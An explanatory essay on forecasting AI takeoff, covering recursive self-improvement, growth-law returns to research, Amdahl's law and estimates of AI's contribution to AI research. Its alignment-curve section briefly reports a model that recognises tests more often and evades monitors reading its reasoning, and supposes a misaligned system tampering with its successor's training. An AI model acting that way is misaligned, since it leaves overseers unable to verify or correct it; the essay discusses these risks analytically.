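# Forecasting capability and alignment progress during rapid AI self-improvement: why the trajectories are so uncertain

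## What a takeoff forecast has to predict

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating much of AI research to far exceeding human experts. Takeoff speed describes how long that period lasts. AI companies now use AI systems in their own research, and better systems may speed up the next round of research. If that effect is strong enough, years of progress could fit into months, but if it is weak, progress will continue at roughly its present pace or slow as the easy discoveries run out.

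In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any person. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) quotes his argument that such a machine "could design even better machines", since designing machines is one of those activities. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would then unquestionably follow.

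Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a machine that can design its successor need not set off an explosion. Each improvement may make the next one harder to find, or research may run short of something the machine cannot supply. Each successor could then take longer to design than the one before.

Good's idea is now usually called recursive self-improvement, an unfortunate term because people use it to mean such different things. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI into AI research, some only to feedback strong enough for faster-than-exponential growth, and others to research that runs without humans. Cunningham and colleagues use a narrower term, self-sustaining acceleration, for progress that speeds up through AI's own contribution while human labour and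 compute (computing power) stay fixed. Research could be fully automated without producing this kind of acceleration.

### The feedback loop

The loop has four steps:

1. AI systems do research on AI. They write code, run experiments and suggest what to try next, alongside human researchers.
2. The research raises algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues give a yardstick: between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the text prediction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700.
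3. Higher efficiency raises capability, because a developer can spend the saved compute on training a stronger system. Effective compute, meaning physical training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, captures this. If the hardware budget doubles while efficiency triples, effective compute rises sixfold.
4. More capable AI does more research, and the loop starts again.

Forecasters use "research effort" to mean the combined input of human researchers, AI researchers and the compute used in experiments. AI can add to its quantity or its quality. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates the potential quantity by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI could generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model produces when doing a researcher's day of work. This gives about 20 million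 researchers, with a factor of ten of uncertainty either way, and assumes expert-level AI systems that cost no more to run than today's.

Head counts of this kind can mislead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out an odd implication of the standard model, that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. The paper therefore distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only the second improves, a company gets more and more AI workers, but their research is still held up by the tasks that none of them can do.

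Neither half of the loop is guaranteed. A model that scores better in general may be no better at the activities that slow research down, and more research may not produce a better model. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts it, a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". Computer chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design better chips, yet chip progress still needed more and more researchers. Chan and colleagues argue that AI may differ in how much of the work it takes over, with each advance speeding up a growing part of the process that produces the next.

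Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of a loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, so errors in the links multiply too. If a forecaster knows each of three links to within a factor of two, and all three errors point the same way, the estimate for the loop can be off by a factor of eight, which is enough to change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

Most of the debate concerns software. A company can use an improved model in its own research almost at once, whereas new chips and data centres take years. A software intelligence explosion is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by software advances, without more hardware. In slower economic loops, better AI earns revenue that buys more compute. These loops can speed up progress even if the software loop is too weak to sustain itself.

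### Three shapes that start out alike

A capability curve plots a measure of what AI systems can do against time. Two measures are common in this field. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Both measures have flaws, and a curve can bend on one while staying straight on the other.

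If outside inputs stay fixed, so that nobody hires more researchers or buys more compute, algorithmic efficiency can follow one of three paths as the self-improvement loop runs. If a 1% rise in efficiency raises the pace of new improvements by less than 1%, efficiency keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If the pace rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If it rises by more than 1%, growth accelerates. Under full automation and without other bottlenecks, the path depends on the returns to research effort, written r, with the dividing line at r = 1.

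All three paths in the table below start with a doubling that takes 4.5 months, the recent pace that Chan and colleagues use. In the accelerating column, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, as their central estimates imply. The fading column is the mirror image of the accelerating one, chosen for illustration. Each cell gives the length of that doubling in months, with the total time elapsed in brackets.

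| Doubling of algorithmic efficiency | Fading | Exponential | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 (4.5) | 4.5 (4.5) | 4.5 (4.5) |
| 2nd | 5.9 (10.4) | 4.5 (9.0) | 3.4 (7.9) |
| 3rd | 7.8 (18.2) | 4.5 (13.5) | 2.6 (10.5) |
| 5th | 13.5 (42.0) | 4.5 (22.5) | 1.5 (14.0) |
| 9th | 40.4 (154) | 4.5 (40.5) | 0.5 (17.2) |

By the ninth doubling, the paths are more than a decade apart. After nine months, however, efficiency has risen by a factor of about 3.4 on the fading path, 4 on the exponential and 5.3 on the accelerating one. A warning would be most useful at this early stage, but nobody can measure algorithmic efficiency well enough to tell the paths apart with confidence. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly progress across the whole process of building a model, one 3.5-fold and the other tenfold.

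In the accelerating column, the doublings shrink so fast that infinitely many of them fit into less than 19 months. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities going to infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues use it to mean only that years of advances happen within months. The second meaning is the one worth forecasting. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a cautionary example from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted this sort of curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. That date has passed without the prediction coming true. AI progress will also meet physical limits, so r must eventually fall below 1. An acceleration can stop much sooner than that if one part of the research stays slow while the rest speeds up, though it could still be a very large event while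 it lasted.

### Duration, rate and the choice of milestones

"Fast" can describe a rate or a duration. A common measure of the rate is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. Takeoff speed is a duration, the time between two named capability milestones, so it depends on the distance between them as well as on the rate.

How much the distance between milestones matters depends on which of the three paths progress follows. If reaching the next milestone requires 100 times more effective compute, all of it from better algorithms, it takes about 16 months on the accelerating path, 30 months on the exponential path and just over six years on the fading path. If it requires 10,000 times more, the accelerating path takes only two or three months longer, while the exponential path takes five years in total and the fading path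 44. Two forecasters who both expect acceleration can therefore disagree a good deal about how hard superintelligence is and still give similar takeoff speeds. If they both expect fading returns, the same disagreement can put their forecasts decades apart.

Current forecasts rely mainly on three milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, a term from the AI Futures Project (a forecasting group) for an AI that fully automates coding in an AI company. The second is top-expert-dominating AI, which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third is superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at virtually all of those tasks. An Automated Coder might still lack research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments and ideas are worth pursuing, so the time between the first and second milestones could be short or long.

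The Automated Coder differs from the "superhuman coder" of *AI 2027*, the scenario that the same group published in April 2025. The superhuman coder has to match a company's best engineers at coding while working much faster and more cheaply, whereas the Automated Coder has to be able to replace the company's whole coding staff. When a forecast moves from the older milestone to the newer one, part of any change in the date may come from the new definition.

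These milestones all concern what AI can do, which is separate from its effects on the world. Cunningham and colleagues describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at optimising algorithms, and perhaps at mathematics and coding, while the abilities that most of the economy needs improve slowly. They also cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. Laboratory experiments, supply chains and regulation would delay the effects of even superhuman systems. Harmful effects may come sooner. Chan and colleagues give the example of a virus, which spreads by itself, and a vaccine, which people have to manufacture and give to patients one at a time.

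### The alignment curve

The alignment curve shows how well developers can, over time, make AI systems pursue intended goals and verify that they do. A takeoff forecast without this curve covers when powerful systems might arrive but not whether anyone could trust them. The level of alignment when a given capability arrives matters more than either curve alone.

The loop could also raise the alignment curve, since AI systems can work on safety research. Models often represent the results as a stock of safety knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. Chan and colleagues mention that AI might speed up safety work but don't estimate by how much, and some of their other points suggest that alignment could get worse. As people do less of the research, they lose both the chance and the expertise to notice faults. A misaligned system could also tamper with its successor's training.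 The alignment curve can therefore fall while capability rises.

Verification is already becoming harder. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card*, the safety documentation for its newest models. According to the excerpts in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, the two models performed much like the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But the stronger of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. If a model recognises tests more often than its predecessor did, the same score is weaker evidence that it is aligned.

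### The quantities a forecast needs

| Quantity | What depends on it | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort | Whether doublings get shorter or longer | Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort |
| AI's contribution to research | How much research effort a better model adds | Randomised trials of stronger against weaker models inside AI companies; the share of technical advances that AI produces |
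| Limits from compute, data and time | How far software can advance on fixed hardware | Trials that vary a team's labour and experimental compute; data spending; length of training runs |
| Passage from efficiency to capability | How much ability an efficiency gain buys | Capability scores against effective compute, at several scales |
| Productivity of safety research | How fast the alignment curve rises | Undetected misbehaviour on hard tests, tracked across model generations against safety effort |
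| Human decisions to speed up or slow down | Whether anyone uses the available speed | R&D budgets, compute given to AI-run research, pauses, binding rules |

METR considers the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress the most uncertain link in the capability loop. A few companies hold much of the evidence needed to estimate it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much AI companies spend on running models for their own research. They would also like to know how readily labour and experimental compute can replace each other (the elasticity of substitution). A randomised experiment would be expensive, so for now they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both.

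Unlike the other items on this list, human decisions can respond to the forecast. A credible prediction of a one-year takeoff might lead a government to impose limits, or a rival company to hurry. Local opposition has already had some effect on hardware. Cunningham and colleagues report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

### Where the question stands at the end of 2026

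Automation of AI research is well advanced. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, attributes over 80% of its approved code to AI, and OpenAI has classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first externally released model to meet the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement in its own risk framework. Salvaggio describes a report of 5 November, commissioned by Anthropic, in which METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had gained in one year what would earlier have taken two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, but with "substantial uncertainty", and outsiders cannot check the figure because Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful. The faster progress is not yet self-sustaining acceleration, since staff and compute have been growing too. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research is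 still too weak to sustain itself but is getting stronger. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at OpenAI and Anthropic, think that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam (2026) argues the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. The dispute is now mostly about how strong the loop is rather than whether it exists.

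## Whether ideas get harder to find faster than AI researchers multiply

Once AI systems do all the research, two effects work against each other. A better algorithm lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, but it also uses up one of the easier discoveries, so the next one takes more work. Progress accelerates only if the first effect is larger. Economists studied the same problem in ordinary science long before AI, and most models of takeoff use their equation.

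### The growth law

The equation is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ is below 1, the rate less than doubles, because researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way.

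The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. A research team of constant size raises efficiency by the same percentage every year if β is 0. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

The economist Charles Jones introduced this law in 1995 to describe whole economies. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Jones thought technology could keep growing exponentially, even as ideas got harder to find, because it also allowed the population to grow. Ideas do get harder to find in practice. Cunningham and colleagues report that β is well above 0 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has needed more and more research. The historical estimates for software and AI algorithms suggest that progress in them would not sustain itself either without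 help from AI.

Under full automation, a company no longer has to hire people to get more research done, because its research effort, E, depends on how many AI researchers its chips can run. If efficiency, A, doubles, the same chips can run twice as many, so research effort is proportional to efficiency, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Chan and colleagues note that this holds exactly if A measures the efficiency of running models. If A measures the efficiency of training them, it holds only if better models add research effort in proportion, an assumption they call potentially questionable.

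Putting kA in place of E gives:

dA/dt = c A^(1+λ−β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, c A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. The condition for acceleration is therefore r = λ/β > 1. A positive β is not enough to rule it out, since ideas can get harder to find while AI research effort grows fast enough to make up for it.

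Notation varies between papers. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β, while Cunningham and colleagues call λ/β the "return to R&D" and write the law in elasticities (the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%). Under the assumptions above, all three versions put the threshold at 1, but their values can differ above or below it. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, for example, λ/β is 1.4 and Ord's r is 1.2.

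### From r to a timetable

Chan and colleagues give an example in which λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Suppose efficiency has just doubled. Ideas are now harder to find, which alone would cut the growth rate by a factor of 2^1.01, or about 2. But there are also twice as many AI researchers, which alone would raise it by a factor of 2^1.40, or about 2.6. Together, these effects make growth 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

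This is the accelerating path from the earlier table of doublings. By the end of the ninth doubling, after about 17 months, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

If the first doubling takes time T, progress becomes ten times faster after 0.9T / (1 − 2^(β−λ)). The table gives the results for other values of r, with β fixed at 1.01 and T at 4.5 months. Only the row for r = 1.39 comes from Chan and colleagues. The other rows are new calculations based on their model.

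| r | λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Months until progress is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.71 | 123% | Never |
| 1.1 | 1.11 | 93% | 60 |
| 1.2 | 1.21 | 87% | 31 |
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 76% | 17 |
| 1.9 | 1.92 | 53% | 9 |
| 2.1 | 2.12 | 46% | 7.5 |

Small differences in r matter most near the threshold. Going from 1.1 to 1.2 roughly halves the wait, while going from 1.9 to 2.1 shortens it by only about a month. With r at 0.7, progress slows but doesn't stop. Efficiency still rises about 2,000-fold over the first 14 years, by which time the pace has fallen to a tenth of its initial rate.

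The 17-month wait depends on λ and the starting pace of progress as well as r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling research effort would more than double the rate of progress, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work. If λ is 1 and β is lower, so that r stays at 1.39, the wait grows to 23 months. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates of yearly progress. Starting from the 3.5-fold estimate, the original example would take about 25 months, and from the tenfold estimate, about 14.

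The example also assumes that research starts at today's pace, though millions of AI researchers would probably speed it up at once. If full automation immediately made progress four times faster, every doubling would take a quarter as long. The further tenfold speed-up would then take about four months.

### How researchers have estimated r

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates λ and β for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The example uses the averages of these estimates.

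The basic idea is to compare how fast efficiency and research effort grow. If both grow exponentially at steady rates, the growth law requires β times the growth rate of efficiency to equal λ times the growth rate of research effort, so r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. For instance, if efficiency quadruples in the time that effort doubles, r is 2.

Ho and Whitfill measured efficiency using existing estimates of the average pace of software progress in each field. They measured research effort by counting papers in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. For language models, they counted papers on natural language processing and deep learning. (Chan and colleagues instead describe the measure as the number of unique authors.) Counting papers partly accounts for differences in researchers' productivity, but it misses many people who train models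 and never publish.

Each field provides only one number, its average pace, for estimating two exponents, so Ho and Whitfill used Bayesian inference. They started with broad assumptions about the exponents, under which exponential growth was the typical outcome, and updated them using the data. They acknowledge that the method cannot reliably estimate λ and β separately, and that the resulting λ can be unrealistically high, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. The timetable above depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio, so it is less reliable than the estimate of r.

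The central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models. The 90% credible interval for language models, the range that contains r with 90% probability if the model and starting assumptions are right, is 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, so both include values at which progress would fade. Even for language models, the timetable is very uncertain. With β at 1.01, progress would become ten times faster in about seven years at the lower end of the interval and in about five months at the upper end.

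Ho and Whitfill tried a second measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and computing budget from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight because it made up roughly that share of research spending. They also used an estimate that efficiency tripled each year. These figures give an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold.

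That result depends heavily on how fast efficiency grew. If it grew 3.5-fold a year, the same calculation gives an r of about 1.09, and if it grew tenfold, r is 2.0. These two higher figures cover the whole process of building a model, while the tripling covers only training efficiency. Choosing a different published measure is therefore enough to change the forecast from fading progress to rapid acceleration.

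Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, concludes from the empirical evidence that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. These estimates don't support a much stronger claim, because they make an r above 1 plausible, and for language models more likely than not, only if research doesn't run short of other inputs. Ho and Whitfill calculate that even a fairly mild dependence on experimental compute would bring all of their estimates below 1.

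### Which way the errors point

The past few years are an imperfect guide to a software intelligence explosion, because developers were using much more compute each year. Some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may have come from the extra compute, or may have been possible only because of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and much smaller gains when they use little. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate in which algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and only 1.5-fold at small scale. If compute stopped growing, developers would no longer get the gains that come from moving to larger scales. Existing estimates of r are therefore probably too high for a software intelligence explosion on fixed hardware.

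Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. Post-training is the work developers do on a model after it has learned to predict text, such as teaching it to follow instructions or reason through problems. Most estimates of r leave out improvements to post-training and to scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools. If the same researchers made these improvements, their output grew faster than the estimates assume and the true r is higher.

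Using counts of papers or authors to measure research effort could bias estimates of r in either direction. For example, language models use residual connections, shortcuts between network layers that draw heavily on computer vision research. A count of language papers leaves that research out, but a broader count would also include many papers that did nothing for language models. The omission biases the estimate only if the omitted research grew at a different rate from the counted research. If it grew more slowly, total research effort also grew more slowly than the count suggests, and r is higher than estimated. If it grew faster, r is lower than estimated.

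Ho and Whitfill think their OpenAI measure probably makes r look too low, because the company benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have grown more slowly than in AI companies. But they also say that academic ideas may contribute little, because nobody knows whether those ideas will work at the scale of the largest models.

The pace of progress may not have been steady either. Ho and Whitfill assume it was, but they point out that the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped it up. A single average would not show such a change.

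We don't reliably know the size of any of these corrections, so we can't add them up to get a better estimate. The first seems to me the most serious, and a better count of researchers would not fix it, because a software intelligence explosion by definition happens with fixed compute and no period in the data had fixed compute.

The growth law may also fail when research grows very quickly. Economists have tested it where inputs and output grow by a few percent a year, but an intelligence explosion could multiply research effort many times over within a few years. The law implies that infinitely many researchers could make infinite progress in five minutes, which is impossible because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

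### How much room is left

The growth law leaves out the physical limits that must eventually push r below 1. Even with r below 1, efficiency in the equation keeps rising forever, only more slowly, so anyone who wants to model a ceiling has to add it separately.

Progress could stop well before it reaches a physical limit. Ord points out that the best possible neural network may be much less capable than some other kind of algorithm using the same compute, and a self-improving AI might never find that algorithm. The data needed to learn some skills may also be missing. He criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue to the limits of intelligence, since one that stopped earlier would produce a very different kind of AI.

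Individual parts of the process also have limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50% of their maximum efficiency, they can improve by a factor of two at most. A bottleneck can have the same effect. Suppose that two steps in training each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces that step's compute to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". While it lasted, it could look much like the start of an explosion.

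How big an acceleration can get depends largely on the room left for improvement. The table below gives the highest possible pace of progress, relative to the starting pace, if r stayed constant until efficiency hit the ceiling. It uses the same growth law, with β at 1.01.

| Room for efficiency to rise | Highest pace if r = 1.1 | Highest pace if r = 1.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.3 times | 2.5 times |
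| 1,000-fold | 2 times | 15 times |
| 1,000,000-fold | 4 times | 219 times |

These are upper bounds, since r would probably decline gradually as efficiency approached the ceiling. They show that an r above 1 is not enough for a large explosion. If efficiency can improve only tenfold, even the central estimate gives a modest, short-lived speed-up.

When progress is accelerating, extra room for improvement adds little time, as the comparison of milestones showed. Someone watching during the first year would therefore learn very little about how far progress would go.

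Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden combined these uncertainties in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, which Forethought published in 2025. They simulated progress after full automation with compute held fixed, using many combinations of three quantities: the immediate jump in the pace of software progress, r, and the distance to the limits of software. In their model, the returns to research get worse as software approaches those limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years of progress would. The inputs are largely judgements, so these percentages reflect informed opinion more than measurement.

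### When returns change along the way

The growth law assumes that λ and β stay constant as efficiency rises, which simplifies the mathematics but has little other support. Ord drops this assumption and lets dA/dt be any function of A, written f(A). He calculates how long efficiency takes to reach a given level by integrating 1/f(A), which adds up the time needed for each small step. If the total stays finite as A goes to infinity, the curve has a singularity, a date at which efficiency becomes infinite.

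Under the simple law with fixed exponents, growth that is faster than exponential always leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this isn't true in general. His main example is:

dA/dt = A log(A)

Here the growth rate keeps rising, but efficiency stays finite at every date. The doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series grows without limit. When r is constant and above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by the same percentage, so the sum is finite.

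Ord thinks growth of this kind could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number grew, for example by learning from the others. He considers this a narrow possibility under equations like these, but a more likely one when each round of research takes time. A forecaster who fits the simple law to accelerating data can therefore get a date for infinity, as von Foerster did, even if the underlying growth would never reach it. For example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would never produce a singularity if the pattern continued, although it looks like the start of one.

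For the same reason, measuring r over a limited period cannot settle the question. Poor returns could improve later, and good returns could collapse at the next bottleneck. Ord still counts an r above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, and he suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling. He expects measurements near the threshold to be too noisy to predict what will happen, and the estimates above are close enough to 1 for that warning to apply.

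The choice of measure adds to the difficulty, because the same progress can look steady on one scale and accelerating on another. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a player of fixed strength have grown exponentially.

Switching to a logarithmic scale doesn't remove a singularity, because if a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But the singularity may still mean little. Ord gives the example of the time horizon, which would become infinite if an AI system never failed at the kinds of task in the test, even though the system could still lack other abilities, such as learning from a few examples.

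Progress could also become dangerously fast without any of this. Ord notes that if AI simply made research ten times faster, and the curve kept its shape, each year would bring a decade of progress. If r were 0.7 and β were 1.01, a tenfold jump in pace at full automation would fade as ideas got harder to find, but the pace would take about 17 months to fall back to today's level. By then, efficiency would have risen about 2,000-fold, which would take about four years at the current pace.

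## How much AI adds to AI research

The condition r > 1 applies once AI systems do all the research. At the end of 2026 they do a large and growing part of it, while people choose the problems, judge the results and step in when an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) gets stuck. A company can hand a lot of this work to AI without its research going much faster.

### Why partial automation gives limited speed-ups

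Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work in a research project and does it ten times faster, while people do the other 20% at their old speed. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 8 days of AI work and 20 days of human work, so it runs about 3.6 times faster. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the project takes almost 21 days and runs about 4.8 times faster. The 20 days of human work remain however fast the AI gets, so the project cannot run more than 5 times faster.

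Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the work that AI does | AI ten times faster | AI a hundred times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Once AI is fast, increasing its share of the work matters more than making it faster. AI that does 90% of the work ten times faster than people gives a bigger speed-up than infinitely fast AI that does 80%. If the share stays at 80% and AI works at human speed, making AI 1% faster makes the project 0.8% faster. When AI is already ten times faster than people, another 1% makes the project 0.29% faster, and at a hundred times faster, 0.04%. The self-improvement loop therefore weakens as AI improves, unless better AI also takes over more tasks.

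Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that human code review has become a bottleneck and that staff now have far more ideas than the company can pursue. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI predicts that its researchers will spend more of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

The formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. A team that can run experiments with little effort may run twenty instead of thinking hard about which one to run, so the gain can be larger than the formula implies. But teams also take on work that was not worth doing before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, but nobody would have spent that long on it, so counting those years as time saved would exaggerate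 the gain.

### Coding, experiments and taste

AI's share is highest in coding. Anthropic attributes 80% of its approved code to Claude and reports that its typical engineer added eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this increase almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guesses that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

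The quality of AI's work has improved along with its quantity. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, although a Claude model judged which sessions succeeded. Hard debugging is still a weakness. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

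AI is also strong at running experiments when someone else has set a clear goal. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so real training runs would gain much less, but the comparison between models is fair.

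In a longer test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in safety research. They closed 97% of the gap between a low and a high benchmark over 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

There is less evidence on research taste. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestions of the best model from November 2025 51% of the time and those of Mythos Preview 64% of the time. On 127 other moments,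 when the researcher's next step was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may therefore be useful for catching bad research decisions, but these results don't support letting it make every decision.

Tests of AI on whole research projects have given mixed results. According to Chan and colleagues, an automated pipeline generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which human reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. They also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research and reports weaknesses in both research taste and execution. None of these tests measures how much AI would speed up a company's research.

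Anthropic argues that research could speed up greatly even if AI never acquired good research taste, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people still set directions, and that is only 5% of the work, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to 20-fold. But setting directions matters more than the time spent on it suggests, because a poorly chosen experiment can waste weeks of computing, however quickly AI carries it out.

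### A condition with three terms

Cunningham and colleagues turn these effects into a condition for self-sustaining acceleration under partial automation. In the growth law, a 1% rise in efficiency changes the pace of new improvements by (1−β)% directly, because ideas get harder to find. Higher efficiency also makes AI more capable. If capability then rises by q%, and each 1% of capability adds p% to research effort, the pace gains another λpq%. Progress accelerates if these effects add up to more than 1%:

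(1 − β) + λpq > 1

Rearranging gives three terms that multiply together:

(λ/β) × p × q > 1

- **λ/β** is the return to research, the quantity that the previous section called r.
- **p** is the response of research effort to capability.
- **q** is the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency.

If research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, as the simple model of full automation assumes, p × q equals 1 and the condition is r > 1 again. While people still do some of the research, p × q is probably lower, so r has to be higher to meet the condition. If p × q were 0.5, for example, r would have to be above 2.

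The condition treats human researchers, AI researchers and experimental compute as parts of a single research effort. This lets Cunningham and colleagues use the history of human research to predict how AI research will progress. The condition also assumes that an extra unit of effort helps equally wherever it comes from, which may be wrong if AI research concentrates on the easier discoveries. Autonomous agents often reach diminishing returns quickly when they optimise algorithms.

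### The calibration

Cunningham and colleagues calculate the return to research using an estimate that efficiency triples each year. Staff and experimental compute have each roughly tripled each year too, so the return is about 1. Their calculation leaves out growth in the compute that runs AI researchers, because nobody outside the companies knows its share of research spending.

This estimate measures capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Across the models in Epoch AI's data, each doubling of training compute is associated with about 4.5 more points. The condition uses the natural logarithm of compute, so q is 4.5 / ln 2, or about 6.5. The estimate assumes that better algorithms raise the score as much as an equivalent increase in training compute would.

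With a return of 1 and a q of 6.5, progress sustains its own acceleration if p is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra ECI point adds more than about 15% to research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which doubles research effort at the threshold rate, compounded continuously. With a return of 1, that is just enough to make the next doubling of efficiency take no longer than the last.

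Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To see whether recent gains have been that large, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching the threshold would take an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points. The comparison is loose because the staff gave their estimate for Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8.

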